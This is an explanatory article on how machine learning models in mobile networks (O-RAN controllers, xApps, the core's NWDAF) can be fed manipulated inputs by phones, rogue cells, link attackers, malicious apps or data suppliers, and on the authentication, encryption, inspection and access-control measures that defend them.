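# Protecting machine learning models in telecommunications networks from manipulated inputs

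## What do machine learning models in a telecom network read, and what do they decide?

A mobile network is the system of antennas, computers and cables that connects phones to one another and to the internet. Operators have always tuned these networks using measurements such as how strong a signal a phone receives, how busy a base station is and how often calls drop. They increasingly feed these measurements to machine learning models, which are programs that learn from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. These models can move phones between base stations, forecast demand, predict which hardware will fail and switch off radio equipment to save power.

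Machine learning models in a telecom network act on data collected elsewhere. For example, a model that picks the best base station for a phone relies on reports about the radio signal. If someone falsifies those reports, the model will choose badly even if it is working correctly. Protecting it requires both ordinary computer security, such as controlling who can write to each database, and statistical checks on whether reports look genuine. Both depend on knowing where the data comes from and what the network does with it.

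### The parts of the network

In the standards, user equipment (UE) means a phone or any other device that connects to the network. Phones connect by radio to base stations, which together form the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which manages subscribers and their data sessions.

A base station used to be a sealed product from one vendor. Open RAN (O-RAN), specified by an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance, splits it into parts that different vendors can supply. According to *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data in such networks, a radio unit at the cell site handles the radio signal, a distributed unit does the next layers of processing, and a centralized unit manages each phone's connection. Phones and radio units produce raw signal data, while the distributed and centralized units condense the traffic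 into standardised figures called key performance measurements (KPMs). The continuous stream of these figures is the network's telemetry.

The telemetry goes to a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform that collects radio data and runs control applications. One type, the near-real-time RIC, runs xApps, which work in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A slower type runs rApps, which work in loops longer than a second, use historical and network-wide data, and send policies to the near-real-time RIC. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run on the base station units and act in under 10 milliseconds. Many of these applications come from third parties.

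The E2 interface links the near-real-time controller to the distributed and centralized units. An xApp subscribes to measurements over E2 and sends commands back over it. According to *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025), those commands can control a connected phone's mobility, change how often a phone wakes to listen for data, and change the priority of a data connection. Inside the controller, applications exchange much of their data through a common database called the shared data layer, where one application writes a measurement and others read it.

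The core network has its own analytics component, the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which collects data from other core functions and returns statistics or predictions. 3GPP, the body that writes the worldwide mobile standards, introduced it in 2017 only to report the load on a network slice (a virtual network within the network). *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (Romero and Suyama, 2025) counts 23 uses by Release 19 of the standards. Since Release 17, the function has had one part that trains models and another that runs them on current data to make predictions. An NWDAF can contain either part or both, so a model may well come from a different machine than the one that runs it.

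Under 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description*, the functions that receive a prediction decide what to do with it, and the NWDAF has no information about their internal logic. A wrong forecast can therefore cause several functions to make bad decisions at once, without the NWDAF receiving any sign of the damage. 3GPP does allow the NWDAF to delete data that came from phones behaving abnormally. There is little evidence about how the NWDAF works in practice. Romero and Suyama found that none of the most widely used open-source 5G projects had included one in its official code, so researchers mostly build their own.

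### One handover from end to end

Traffic steering means choosing which cell (a base station's coverage area) should serve a phone. The O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), an open-source project that writes reference software for Open RAN, has published a traffic steering design that researchers often use. O-RAN SC's *Traffic Steering Use Case* aims to improve service most for the worst-served priority traffic, and it measures quality of experience (QoE) as a phone's average throughput over a time window. The design is reference code and doesn't show what any commercial operator runs, but its documentation is detailed enough to follow a single decision from start to finish.

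The chain begins with a monitoring xApp, which receives measurements from the base station units over E2 and writes them to the database. O-RAN SC's *Anomaly Detection Overview* lists the fields of a phone's record: an identifier for the phone, its cell and its distributed unit, three figures for signal strength and quality, the share of radio resources in use, actual and target throughput, a position and a time. The record has no field for a signature or other proof of origin. Every later step depends on the phone and the base station reporting true values, and on nobody changing the record on its way to the database or after it arrives.

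Next, an anomaly detection xApp reads the records and picks out phones with poor service. It uses an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees. Each tree splits the data at random values of random fields until every record is separated from the rest. An unusual record takes fewer splits to separate than one with many near neighbours, so a short average path through the trees marks an anomaly. The xApp then identifies what has degraded, such as signal strength, and applies a throughput threshold to decide which cases qualify for a handover. It is unclear how often it does this, because the overview gives a cycle of 10 milliseconds, but the code's own documentation, O-RAN SC's *ric-app-ad*, has the xApp reading live data every half second.

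If the xApp finds no saved model when it starts, it trains the detector on older records from the same database that supplies the live data. Someone with write access to that database could therefore distort both the detector's live input and its learned baseline for normal data.

Here, "anomaly detection" means finding phones that get bad service. The xApp does not check for false reports, so it is not designed to flag a forged record that describes excellent service. No other component in this pipeline screens for manipulated data.

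The detector sends its list to the steering xApp, which passes the names to a forecasting xApp. According to *Rogue Cell* (2025), a paper about an attack by a dishonest cell, the forecaster trains a vector autoregression for every neighbouring cell of the phone. That is a standard way to predict several measurements together:

y(t) = c + A₁·y(t−1) + … + Aₚ·y(t−p) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the list of measurements at time t, c is a list of constants, the A's are tables of weights estimated in training, p is the number of past time steps used, and e(t) is the part the model doesn't explain. The model forecasts each measurement as a constant plus a weighted sum of recent values of all the measurements, so a falsified throughput series can shift the forecast for any measurement that gives throughput a nonzero weight.

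The detector needed the phone's own record, but the forecaster also needs figures about neighbouring cells that do not serve the phone, so more sources have to be trusted. Each neighbouring cell in effect supplies the data used to judge it as a candidate.

The forecaster returns a predicted download and upload speed for each cell. O-RAN SC's *User's Guide* gives a sample for a phone named "Train passenger 2", with download forecasts of 2,000,000, 1,000,000 and 5,000,000 for its three cells (the guide gives no unit). The steering xApp treats the first cell in the message as the one now serving the phone. The slower controller sends the xApp a policy, which in this example contains a single number, 5. This means the xApp should hand the phone over if its current cell's download speed is 5% below that of any neighbour. The third cell's forecast is far higher than the first's, so the xApp orders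 a move from the first cell to the third.

A smaller gap would be enough. With the serving cell at 2,000,000, a neighbour would pass the 5% test with a forecast just over 2,100,000. When the forecasts are close, a small exaggeration can change the decision, and small exaggerations are the hardest to notice. The decision also depends on the order of the cells in the message, the threshold in the policy, and the detector's list, since a phone that never appears on the list never gets a forecast.

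In the last step, as *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) describes it, a separate RAN control xApp sends the command over E2 to the base station. O-RAN SC makes that xApp optional. The steering xApp can instead send the command directly to another address, which it reads from a configuration file, so that file needs protection too. Once the phone has moved, its new measurements enter the database and the loop starts again.

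The sequence has been stable for years. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) traced nearly the same steps in an earlier release of the software. O-RAN SC's *QoE Prediction assist xApp Overview* describes a later variant that moves the forecasting to a separate machine learning framework, which adds another component and another pair of messages that have to be genuine. No version's documented flow includes a step that compares a measurement with an independent source before the phone moves.

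### Other uses, and how long each can wait

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, covers several of the many uses other than steering.

| Use | What the model reads | What it decides | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Load on each cell, phone measurements | Which phones or traffic to move from crowded cells | 10 ms to 1 s as an xApp |
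| Energy saving | Traffic levels across an area | Which cells to switch off and on | Above 1 s, usually as an rApp |
| Fault prediction | Health data from hardware such as disk drives | Which parts to replace early | Probably hours or days |
| Log analysis | Error codes and text logs | The likely cause of a fault | Probably seconds to minutes |
| Ticket analysis | Trouble reports in ordinary language | Which support team should take the case | Probably minutes |

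ETSI gives no deadlines for these tasks. The first two times are based on the controller that runs the application, and the other three are estimates based on the nature of the work. These differences matter for defence because an engineer can review a maintenance schedule before anyone acts on it, but a steering decision leaves no time for human review and little time for a second program to check it.

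Ticket analysis also differs from the other uses because customers write part of the input, so an outsider can give the model text without breaking into any system.

### What integrity means for a deployed model

A deployed model has integrity when its inputs, parameters and running code are what they are supposed to be. In the steering example, the inputs are intact if the record for Train passenger 2 holds what the phone and base station measured. The parameters are intact if the trees in the isolation forest are the ones that untampered training produced. The code is intact if the program in memory is the one the operator approved. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, so checking one reveals little about the others. For example, the approved program can run unaltered on forged measurements.

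*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended task and "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". This description of the harm complements the definition by inputs, parameters and code, which an operator can use to decide what to inspect before the harm occurs.

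Evasion, one of the three main ways to attack a model, means altering the data that a trained model reads so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. ETSI gives the example of a model that manages handovers, where slight changes to the input signals could move phones to worse cells.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training data, and the model learns incorrect patterns from it. ETSI gives the example of models that diagnose the root cause of network faults. An attacker who tampered with the training set could make such a model identify the wrong cause and send the repair team to the wrong place. Vassilev and colleagues also count direct changes to a model's parameters as poisoning, which they call model poisoning.

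A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern is present in the input. A load balancing model with a backdoor might spread traffic sensibly for months and then, when the pattern arrives, overload particular cells. Ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor because the test data will not contain the pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that usually require control of both the training data and the live data, though an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

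The line between evasion and poisoning is less clear in a real pipeline. The steering forecaster trains on recent measurements and immediately predicts from them, so a single false series corrupts both the training data and the live input. This counts as both evasion and poisoning, and papers on Open RAN do not all use the terms the same way. It is more useful for an operator to ask which data the attacker had to tamper with.

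Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy, but an operator sees these failures in the same data as attacks. If a sensor sticks at one value, the input is wrong and therefore lacks integrity by the definition above, even though nobody has attacked anything. If a football match brings 40,000 phones to a quiet district, every measurement is accurate and the code and parameters are intact, but the model may still choose badly because it was not trained on such traffic.

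In a harmless example from O-RAN SC's own software, the developers had users fill the detector's database from a static sample file until the live feed from the monitoring xApp was ready. The detector processes those rows exactly as it would process reports from real phones. Invented, stale and malicious records can look alike from the numbers alone, but they call for different responses. A faulty sensor needs repair, new traffic calls for new training data, and an attacker has to be shut out.

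## Who can manipulate the inputs, and what do they gain?

An attacker can falsify a measurement at its source, on its way to the controller or after it reaches the database. Each position gives control over different data and requires different access. A phone's owner needs only a subscription but controls just one record among thousands. A company that supplies training data may influence everything a model learns, but it first needs a contract with the operator. Some attackers want money, while others want to disrupt the network or hide another attack.

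A threat analysis by Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Deutsche Telekom, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, sorts attackers by what they can access and what they know. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in April 2025. It lists six kinds of attacker: application developers, developers of the controller platform, suppliers of the container software that runs the applications, hardware suppliers, phones, and providers of data or models. The insiders need not be dishonest, because an outsider can break into a supplier and reach the operator through its product, as happened to customers of the software company SolarWinds. The list has no separate entry for a rival operator's cell or for someone who intercepts messages, so those two positions need other sources.

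### A phone that sends false signals

A phone measures the signal strength of its own cell and neighbouring cells and reports the results. Someone who controls the phone's radio software can change those reports. Ordinary apps don't write these reports, so the attacker would probably need a modified modem or a programmable radio that poses as a phone. Even then, the phone can't set every field in its record, because the base station counts the data it delivers and the radio resources it uses. The phone can affect those counts only by behaving differently, for example by downloading more.

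The Ben-Gurion researchers used a phone as the attacker in their demonstration. They assumed that its owner could alter the phone's data, knew what the steering model was for, and could see which cell was serving the phone. In their scenario, a phone with excellent reception makes its signal look poor while it keeps its good service. The owner gains little directly, so the likely motive is disruption. The network has to analyse the phone, raise an alert and perhaps hand it over to another cell. Many such phones could waste capacity, because every handover uses resources, and exhaust the staff who read the alerts.

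The experiment was much smaller than the scenario. The researchers used the "Cherry" release of the O-RAN SC software, which had no forecasting xApp and could run this use case only offline, on a fixed dataset from a simulator. They attacked one part of the anomaly detector, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) that sorted signal records into excellent, good, average and poor. Thresholds set by experts defined the true category. A search method called HopSkipJump started from one poor and one excellent record and repeatedly adjusted the record using the classifier's outputs, producing one that the classifier labelled poor but the thresholds labelled excellent.

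This shows that the classifier has such errors to exploit, but not how often a phone could exploit them, because the evidence is a single case with no success rate. A real phone would also get much less feedback than the search did, since it can observe only whether the network moves it to another cell.

In the same analysis, Mayhoub and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that phones could poison the steering models. Operators retrain the models on collected data, so false reports can become training data. The researchers describe this as a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internal details. But in their own table of capabilities, a phone's owner knows only the model's general task and what raw data it uses, and so would need inside help or a cruder method. A single phone would also probably have little influence among thousands of honest ones, which may be why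 they mention botnets, large groups of hijacked devices that one attacker controls.

An attacker near a cell can also change the radio conditions instead of the reports. A jammer transmits noise on the network's frequencies, and the phones accurately report poor reception. The steering model may then move them away from a working cell. Checking the reports' origin or accuracy would not reveal the attack, because the reports are true.

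### A cell run by another operator

A base station can falsify much more data than a phone can. It reports its own load and throughput, and it compiles many of the figures about the phones it serves. A dishonest base station operator doesn't have to break into anything, because the station already sends reports to the controller.

This position matters most when several companies share a network. Operators share radio equipment to save money, so one company's customers may use another's cells. *Rogue Cell* bases the attacker's motive on this arrangement. If one controller steers phones among cells with different owners, and the companies pay each other according to the phones or traffic each carries, a company can earn more by drawing phones to its own cells. The controller relies on that same company's figures to decide where the phones should go.

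In the paper's attack, APATE (short for "adversarial perturbation against traffic efficiency"), a malicious cell inflates the performance figures it reports about itself. This raises the cell's forecast, so the steering xApp sends phones to that cell. The cell does not have to tamper with the controller, the model's code or any other cell's data.

To test this, the researchers connected the O-RAN SC's reference controller software to a simulated wireless network with six cells and 50 phones. They compared runs in which every cell sent accurate reports with runs in which one cell sent false ones. That cell served an average of 4.27 phones when its reports were accurate and 10.61 when they were false.

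The second average is 248.5% *of* the first, so the malicious cell had about two and a half times as many phones, an increase of 148.5%. The paper overstates this as a 248.5% greater allocation. The effect is still large. An even split of 50 phones over six cells would give each cell about 8.3, and the malicious cell went from roughly half that number to about a quarter above it.

The paper doesn't state how many runs it averaged, so it's hard to judge how much the result would vary. The network was also small, and real phones might have more or fewer cells to choose from. The reports travelled over a REST link, a common type of web connection, rather than over E2 as in a real deployment. This probably matters less than it seems, because E2 security can prove that a report came from a particular cell and that nobody changed it on the way, but a false report written by the cell itself would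 pass both checks.

Bad service after the handover might not expose the cell either. The O-RAN SC detector relies on throughput reported by the base station units that serve the phones, so a cell that exaggerated its capacity to attract a phone could also exaggerate the service the phone receives. The controller would need another source, such as measurements from the phone's own applications, to detect the exaggeration. *Rogue Cell* proposes a detector called MARRS that looks for inconsistencies across the network's reports.

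A business partner has more to lose than an anonymous attacker because its contract and reputation are at risk. That is a reason to expect small exaggerations, which it could explain as measurement error. Small exaggerations could still benefit the partner if the threshold is as low as the 5% in the O-RAN SC example.

The number of phones that move does not show how much their users are harmed. A wrong choice of cell may not affect a user if both cells have spare capacity, but it may ruin a video call if the new cell is full. In *Alteración de datos E2E*, Luo Chen, Segura and colleagues at the University of Málaga (2024) analysed both poisoning and evasion in an end-to-end scenario and looked at the direct effects on users' perception of the service. For an operator, these effects are a better measure of harm than a model's error rate.

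### Someone on the link

An attacker between the base stations and the controller can alter reports sent by uncompromised equipment. Mayhoub and colleagues describe two ways to get false measurements into the near-real-time control loop: impersonating a source on the E2 interface, and taking over a base station unit that uses it. Impersonation works only if the controller accepts messages without properly checking who sent them. Messages from a hijacked unit pass that check because the unit is a genuine source.

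Unlike a rogue cell, this attacker can change the figures of several cells at once. To empty a particular cell, the attacker could lower its reported throughput and raise its neighbours'. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) examines this kind of interference across several uses of the near-real-time controller. In its scenario, the attacker changes values in measurement reports to make the controller take wrong decisions. The paper calls this poisoning, but the usual term is evasion unless the operator also trains a model on the same reports.

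*Open RAN*, an article by Salim and Lin from the security company Trend Micro, describes two vulnerabilities in the O-RAN SC's reference code that affect E2, one caused by insufficient access control and the other by faulty message handling. An attacker who exploited them could make E2 services fail or behave abnormally, which would worsen the network's performance. Salim and Lin also found vulnerabilities in the message router that applications inside the controller use to communicate, so an attacker who got inside the controller could interfere with their messages too.

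The reported effect of these flaws is mainly disruption. Changing a throughput figure without being detected is harder, because the attacker has to produce a message that the controller accepts as normal. The flaws are in reference code, and a commercial vendor may have fixed them or written different software.

### An application with write access to shared data

An xApp that can write to the shared data layer can change the measurements that other xApps read, for any phone or cell in the database. It can do this after the measurements have passed every check on the E2 link.

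According to *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), a malicious xApp is also cheaper than the alternatives, because the attacker doesn't need to buy radio equipment for a jammer or connect a fake base station unit to the network. The paper assumes that the xApp can read and write shared data, citing an O-RAN Alliance study that found no robust authentication or authorisation for the databases. The cost comparison leaves out the difficulty of getting the operator to install the xApp. The attacker could offer a useful application with a hidden function or break into an honest developer's systems, either of which could take more time than money.

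The attacker in this paper wants to avoid detection by an xApp that uses a machine learning model to look for anomalies in control messages. A malicious xApp replaces some characters in those messages with others that look almost the same, such as letters from another alphabet. A person would probably read the altered message as normal, but a computer stores the characters as different codes, and the detector can miss the anomaly. This gives the attacker time to do what the detector would otherwise have caught.

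Other researchers have studied malicious applications meant to degrade network performance. *Rogue Cell* summarises a testbed experiment in which an xApp reduced network capacity by misleading a model that classifies interference. Moustafa (2024) and others demonstrated evasion attacks on an xApp that manages phones' connections. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2026) used an emulator and a testbed to test attacks that meet the controller's strict time limits.

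How much harm an application can do depends on its job and its permissions. The Ben-Gurion analysis assumes that a dishonest developer controls only their own application. If that application collects measurements, the developer can alter raw data that many others use. If it trains models, the developer can change the training set. An application that only acts on finished predictions gives the developer much less opportunity to do harm. However, even an application with a minor job can alter data that others depend on if it has write access to the shared database. By contrast, the analysis assumes that a supplier of the container software or the hardware can control every program that runs on it.

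### A supplier of training data

Operators can get training data, labels or finished models from other companies. A dishonest supplier, or an attacker who has broken into a supplier's systems, can add false examples or mislabel real ones. The operator then trains a model on that data or installs one already trained on it, and the errors may affect every later prediction.

The Ben-Gurion researchers assume that such a supplier may fully control the training set, the training process and the model, and may also control some phones on the network. A backdoor usually needs both kinds of access. The supplier could plant the backdoor during training and use those phones to send the triggering pattern months later.

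According to the O-RAN Alliance's threat catalogue, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), simple poisoning may require an attacker who controls one data source to know only what goes into the model and what comes out. Someone who can also query the training database can learn more about the model and aim the false data better. An attacker who knows the algorithm and its settings can change the data gradually, so that no single batch looks unusual. The catalogue describes such slow poisoning as potentially very hard to detect.

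Developers often save time by adapting an existing model to a new task. According to the catalogue, the effects of poisoned training data can also carry over from the first model to the second. An operator might therefore check its own training data carefully and still inherit a problem from data it has never seen.

The catalogue includes manipulated outputs that lead the network to treat a subscriber or group of subscribers unfairly or preferentially. A dishonest supplier might sell better service to some customers at the expense of others, although the catalogue does not describe such a scheme. It also covers outputs so wrong that network elements fail, which would suit an attacker who wants disruption. The catalogue sets no requirements, and a threat's inclusion is not evidence that anyone has carried it out.

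### How many of these attacks are realistic?

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (2025), Sanon, Sant and Schotten argue that operators shouldn't spend money defending against every attack in the literature. They rate published methods for computing manipulated inputs by whether an attacker could use them against a future mobile network. "Realistic" methods have a reasonable chance of success and measurable effects. "Solvable" methods would work, but existing defences can stop them. "Unrealistic" methods are unlikely to occur unless the operator is negligent, and "impractical" methods cost the attacker too much.

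The counts in the table are based on the paper's 12 entries, one of which covers two related methods. A black-box method, unlike a white-box one, doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals.

| Rating | White-box entries | Black-box entries |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |
| Solvable | 0 | 3 |
| Unrealistic | 1 | 1 |
| Impractical | 2 | 0 |

The sceptical case is strongest for the black-box methods. One involves sending the model many slightly different inputs and studying its answers. An operator can watch for such queries and limit how many it allows. The phone demonstration has a related weakness, because the attacker would need far more answers than a real phone could get.

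The ratings of the white-box methods are harder to defend. The paper calls white-box attacks "the most severe but least practical", yet all five methods it rates realistic are white-box. It rates one method unrealistic partly because the attacker needs access to the model, but the realistic methods need that access too. The difference seems to be that the realistic methods are fast and need little computation, which helps only an attacker who already has the model or something close to it. Sanon and colleagues based these ratings on judgement and did not test the attacks on a network.

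The Ben-Gurion analysis describes how attackers can work without the exact model. They train a copy on similar data, find inputs that mislead the copy and then use them on the original. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Copying would be easier if the network ran something close to the O-RAN SC's public design. The attacker would still need representative data and some way to deliver the altered input.

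Sanon and colleagues also make an economic argument about robust models, which are models trained to resist manipulated inputs. They borrow a formula in which risk equals the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are manipulated. If every manipulated input succeeds, the model is right on 95% of the remaining 99%:

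0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405

A robust model therefore has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting its extra training cost. This allows a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Robust training often lowers accuracy on genuine data by more than that, so the paper concludes that most organisations should prefer the more accurate model and defend it in other ways.

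The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which the paper acknowledges is sometimes false. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the robust model is equally accurate on genuine and manipulated inputs, the break-even accuracy falls to about 86%. The answer then depends mainly on how much harm a successful attack does, and nobody has good figures for that in mobile networks.

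The paper's training costs are also a poor guide to the cost of training network models. It gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 for ordinary training, with no currency, and cites a paper on the energy use of deep learning research for those figures. It puts robust training at 100 to 1,000 times as much. A small forecasting model like the one in the O-RAN SC's steering design would almost certainly cost far less to train.

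The advice to follow feasibility is sound, but the ratings cover methods of calculation more than attackers' positions. A rogue cell already controls its own reports, and an xApp with write access already controls shared records, so these attackers have largely done the hard part before they choose a method. An attacker with only a phone can easily access the network but has little control over the data and gets little feedback. Operators setting priorities should probably first consider who can write which data, and only then how sophisticated the changes might be.

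### Incidents in live networks

None of the studies above reports anyone manipulating a machine learning model in a live commercial network. The phone demonstration used a fixed dataset, the rogue cell ran in a simulator, and the experiments with malicious applications used emulators or testbeds. Salim and Lin found real flaws, but in reference software, not in an operator's network.

This absence is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Sanon and colleagues point out that operators have deployed few machine learning models and that researchers lack real-world datasets, so there have been few chances to attack these models or to study attacks on them. Operators also have commercial reasons not to publicise a security failure, and they might not recognise one. If a partner's cell exaggerated modestly, the operator would see slightly worse service and a somewhat larger bill, both of which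 have many ordinary explanations.

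## How can the network check where its data come from?

A network can check who sent a measurement, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether the application that stored it had permission to write it. These checks keep out impostors and limit how much data a dishonest insider can reach. They don't show that a measurement is correct, so a genuine cell that reports falsely high throughput will pass all of them.

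### From the phone to the controller

A phone and the network authenticate each other when the phone connects, using a secret key on the SIM card. The phone then encrypts its messages and adds a code that lets the network detect changes. This stops a stranger from sending reports in another customer's name, but customers can still send false reports in their own names.

The phone's messages next cross the fronthaul, the link between the radio unit and the distributed unit. The phone's encryption still covers them there, but not the control and timing messages that the two units exchange. In its annual security update, the O-RAN Alliance (2025) lists encryption for those messages as optional. The Alliance also notes that 802.1X, the access control it specifies for this link, authenticates devices plugged into the link but not the data they then send. Interference with these messages could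 disrupt the radio service, and the measurements would then accurately show poor service.

For E2, the Alliance specifies IPsec, a set of protocols for secure links. Before the link opens, the controller and the base station unit exchange certificates. A certificate is a file that ties a name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of an authority the operator trusts. Each side proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two agree on new keys for the session. The sender encrypts every packet and adds a sequence number and a check value, which it calculates from the contents and a session key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards any packet whose check value doesn't match.

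The sequence number prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine packet and sends it again later. Without it, someone could record a cell's reports at 3 a.m., when the cell is nearly empty, and resend them at rush hour. The numbers would be genuine, but the steering model would send more phones to a full cell.

IPsec stops attackers from impersonating a base station unit or altering its reports in transit, but it does not stop false reports from a hijacked unit or from someone who has stolen the unit's private key.

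### What IPsec costs

Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, measured the effect of adding IPsec to an E2 link. IPsec added at least 57 bytes to each packet, and more if the sender had to pad the packet to fit the encryption's fixed block size. One 62-byte packet grew by 76 bytes, to 138.

An extra 57 bytes matters more for small messages than for large ones. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, report measurement messages of about 100 bytes with one phone per cell and about 200 bytes with 20 phones. The overhead would be at least 57% for the smaller messages and at least 28% for the larger ones, compared with about 4% for a full internet packet of 1,500 bytes.

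Delay matters more to a control loop, but Groen and colleagues found that encryption added at most 50 microseconds of processing per packet, or 0.5% of the shortest near-real-time loop. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 57-byte figure and describes the overhead as significant, saying it could affect real-time performance, but the measurements on E2 don't support much concern about delay.

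Processing power is a more serious limit. It capped encrypted traffic at 505 to 1,370 megabits per second (Mbps), depending on the algorithm. AES-GCM, which can encrypt several blocks in parallel, was the fastest. Longer keys made almost no difference, so an operator has little reason to choose shorter ones. E2 traffic in the same test network averaged only 3.5 Mbps for ten phones, so even the slowest algorithm could handle about 144 times as much.

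A busy base station might still need a faster processor or special encryption hardware, because it also runs other tasks. Groen and colleagues also suggest sending fewer reports. Lengthening the interval between reports from 250 to 333 milliseconds reduced E2 traffic by about a quarter. However, the models and any program that screens the data for manipulation would then work with older data.

### Searching E2 messages for known attacks

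A genuine base station unit can also send messages that attack the controller's software. E2 messages use a compact binary format that the controller has to decode. Some fields can hold arbitrary text, and an attacker can fill them with a pattern that triggers a fault in the software. The message still follows the format, so a basic format check will accept it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues built an inspector that looks for such patterns at the point where E2 messages enter the controller. It searches each message as a string of characters before the decoder runs, which saves time and keeps known attacks away from the decoder. If it finds a pattern, it passes the message to a mitigation unit, which drops the message, blocks the sender, reports the attack or does several of these, depending on the operator's policy.

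The researchers tested the inspector on FlexRIC, an open-source controller, using a commercial emulator in place of the radio network. The emulated network had four base station units and 12 cells. Two of the units were malicious, and half of their messages contained attack patterns. The researchers did ten runs of 100 seconds each. The table shows the delays with ten phones per cell.

| Message | Approximate size | Average delay | Longest delay |
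|---|---|---|---|
| Setup request | 25,000 bytes | 17.22 ms | 66.54 ms |
| Measurement message | 150 bytes | 0.13 ms | 0.68 ms |
| Reply to a subscription | 38 bytes | 0.024 ms | 0.037 ms |
| Reply to a cancelled subscription | 22 bytes | 0.017 ms | 0.044 ms |

A base station unit sends a setup request only when it starts or reconnects, so the longer delay doesn't affect routine control. The 0.13-millisecond delay to measurement messages does, but it is a small part of even a 10-millisecond control loop. In a larger test with 500 phones, the average inspection time was 1.52 milliseconds.

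The inspector used 100 signatures, or known attack patterns, from a public database of software vulnerabilities. It compares the message with each signature in turn, so 1,000 signatures would probably take about ten times as long. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest switching to an algorithm that searches for all the signatures at once if the list grows.

The inspector detected 100% of the malicious messages. The test shows that the search is fast and works as intended, but it provides little evidence of how the inspector would perform against a real attacker, because the emulator injected patterns from the same 100 known attacks. The researchers attribute the result to the fixed rules and acknowledge that an attacker could alter a pattern to avoid a match.

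The inspector also can't detect a false measurement. If a cell reports a throughput of 20 Mbps when the true value is 10, the message contains an ordinary number and no attack pattern. The inspector protects the software that receives the data, and the same paper uses a separate screen for suspicious measurements.

In 2024, the O-RAN Alliance added a requirement for the near-real-time controller to validate its E2 input. Validation can include rejecting impossible values, such as a negative throughput. This usefully complements the signature search because it doesn't depend on having seen the attack before, but false values that are plausible will still pass.

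### What an xApp may read and write

The network also needs to control which applications can change measurements once they are in the shared data layer. Gajjar and colleagues describe several checks, set out in the O-RAN Alliance's specifications, that an xApp must pass before it may reach that layer. The developer signs the xApp's package, and the operator's management system verifies the signature before installation. The operator then links the xApp's identifier to a certificate that the operator has signed. When the xApp starts, it and the controller authenticate each other over TLS, the protocol that also secures websites.

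The controller also has to decide what the xApp may do there. Under role-based access control, the operator gives each application a role with fixed permissions. Attribute-based control adds conditions, such as the application's function or the situation it is working in. In the steering example, the monitoring xApp needs to write measurements, while the anomaly detection and forecasting xApps only need to read them. An attribute-based rule could also limit the forecasting xApp to reading data about cells near the phones on the current list.

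These rules protect measurements only if the roles are narrow. An operator might give the forecasting xApp write access because that is easier to set up, and the xApp's certificate and signature would still be valid.

An application with write access might have to change very little to crash an anomaly detector. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, putting look-alike characters in five of 1,016 control messages crashed all ten tested versions of a conventional detector, each at the first altered message. The researchers edited the dataset instead of running a malicious xApp on a live controller, so the experiment shows the effect of write access but not how easily an attacker could get it. Read-only access would have prevented the change, and a check for permitted characters would probably have caught it.

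The monitoring xApp needs write access, but an operator could limit the damage from a compromised one by letting it add records without editing existing ones. It would also make sense to review its code more carefully than that of a read-only application.

A signature shows who released a package and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the code is safe. Gajjar and colleagues cite research in which signed xApps used unprotected E2 functions to extract data or manipulate the scheduling of radio resources. They also warn that an xApp can contain dormant code that becomes active after installation, and that most controllers don't monitor how running applications behave. Attestation, which checks whether running code has changed, would not reveal code that was harmful when the operator approved it.

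### Permission to collect data in the core

The core has a similar problem, but more functions take part in each exchange. For example, the NWDAF might need data from the function that tracks phones' movements. Several consumers may want the same data, so 3GPP added a data collection coordination function (DCCF), which can collect the data once and distribute them to every consumer. The network repository function (NRF) keeps a register of core functions and issues access tokens, which are digital permits to use a particular service.

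3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* sets out the following steps for a request from the NWDAF:

1. The NWDAF gets a token from the NRF that allows it to use the DCCF.
2. The NWDAF sends the DCCF its request, the token and a signed statement of the NWDAF's identity.
3. The DCCF verifies the token and works out which function has the data.
4. The DCCF asks the NRF for a token to use that function, and supplies its own identity as well as the NWDAF's. The NRF checks that both have permission.
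5. The DCCF presents the new token and the NWDAF's signed statement to the function that has the data. That function authenticates the NWDAF, verifies the token and checks that it includes the DCCF's identity.
6. The function sends the data to the DCCF, which forwards them to the NWDAF.

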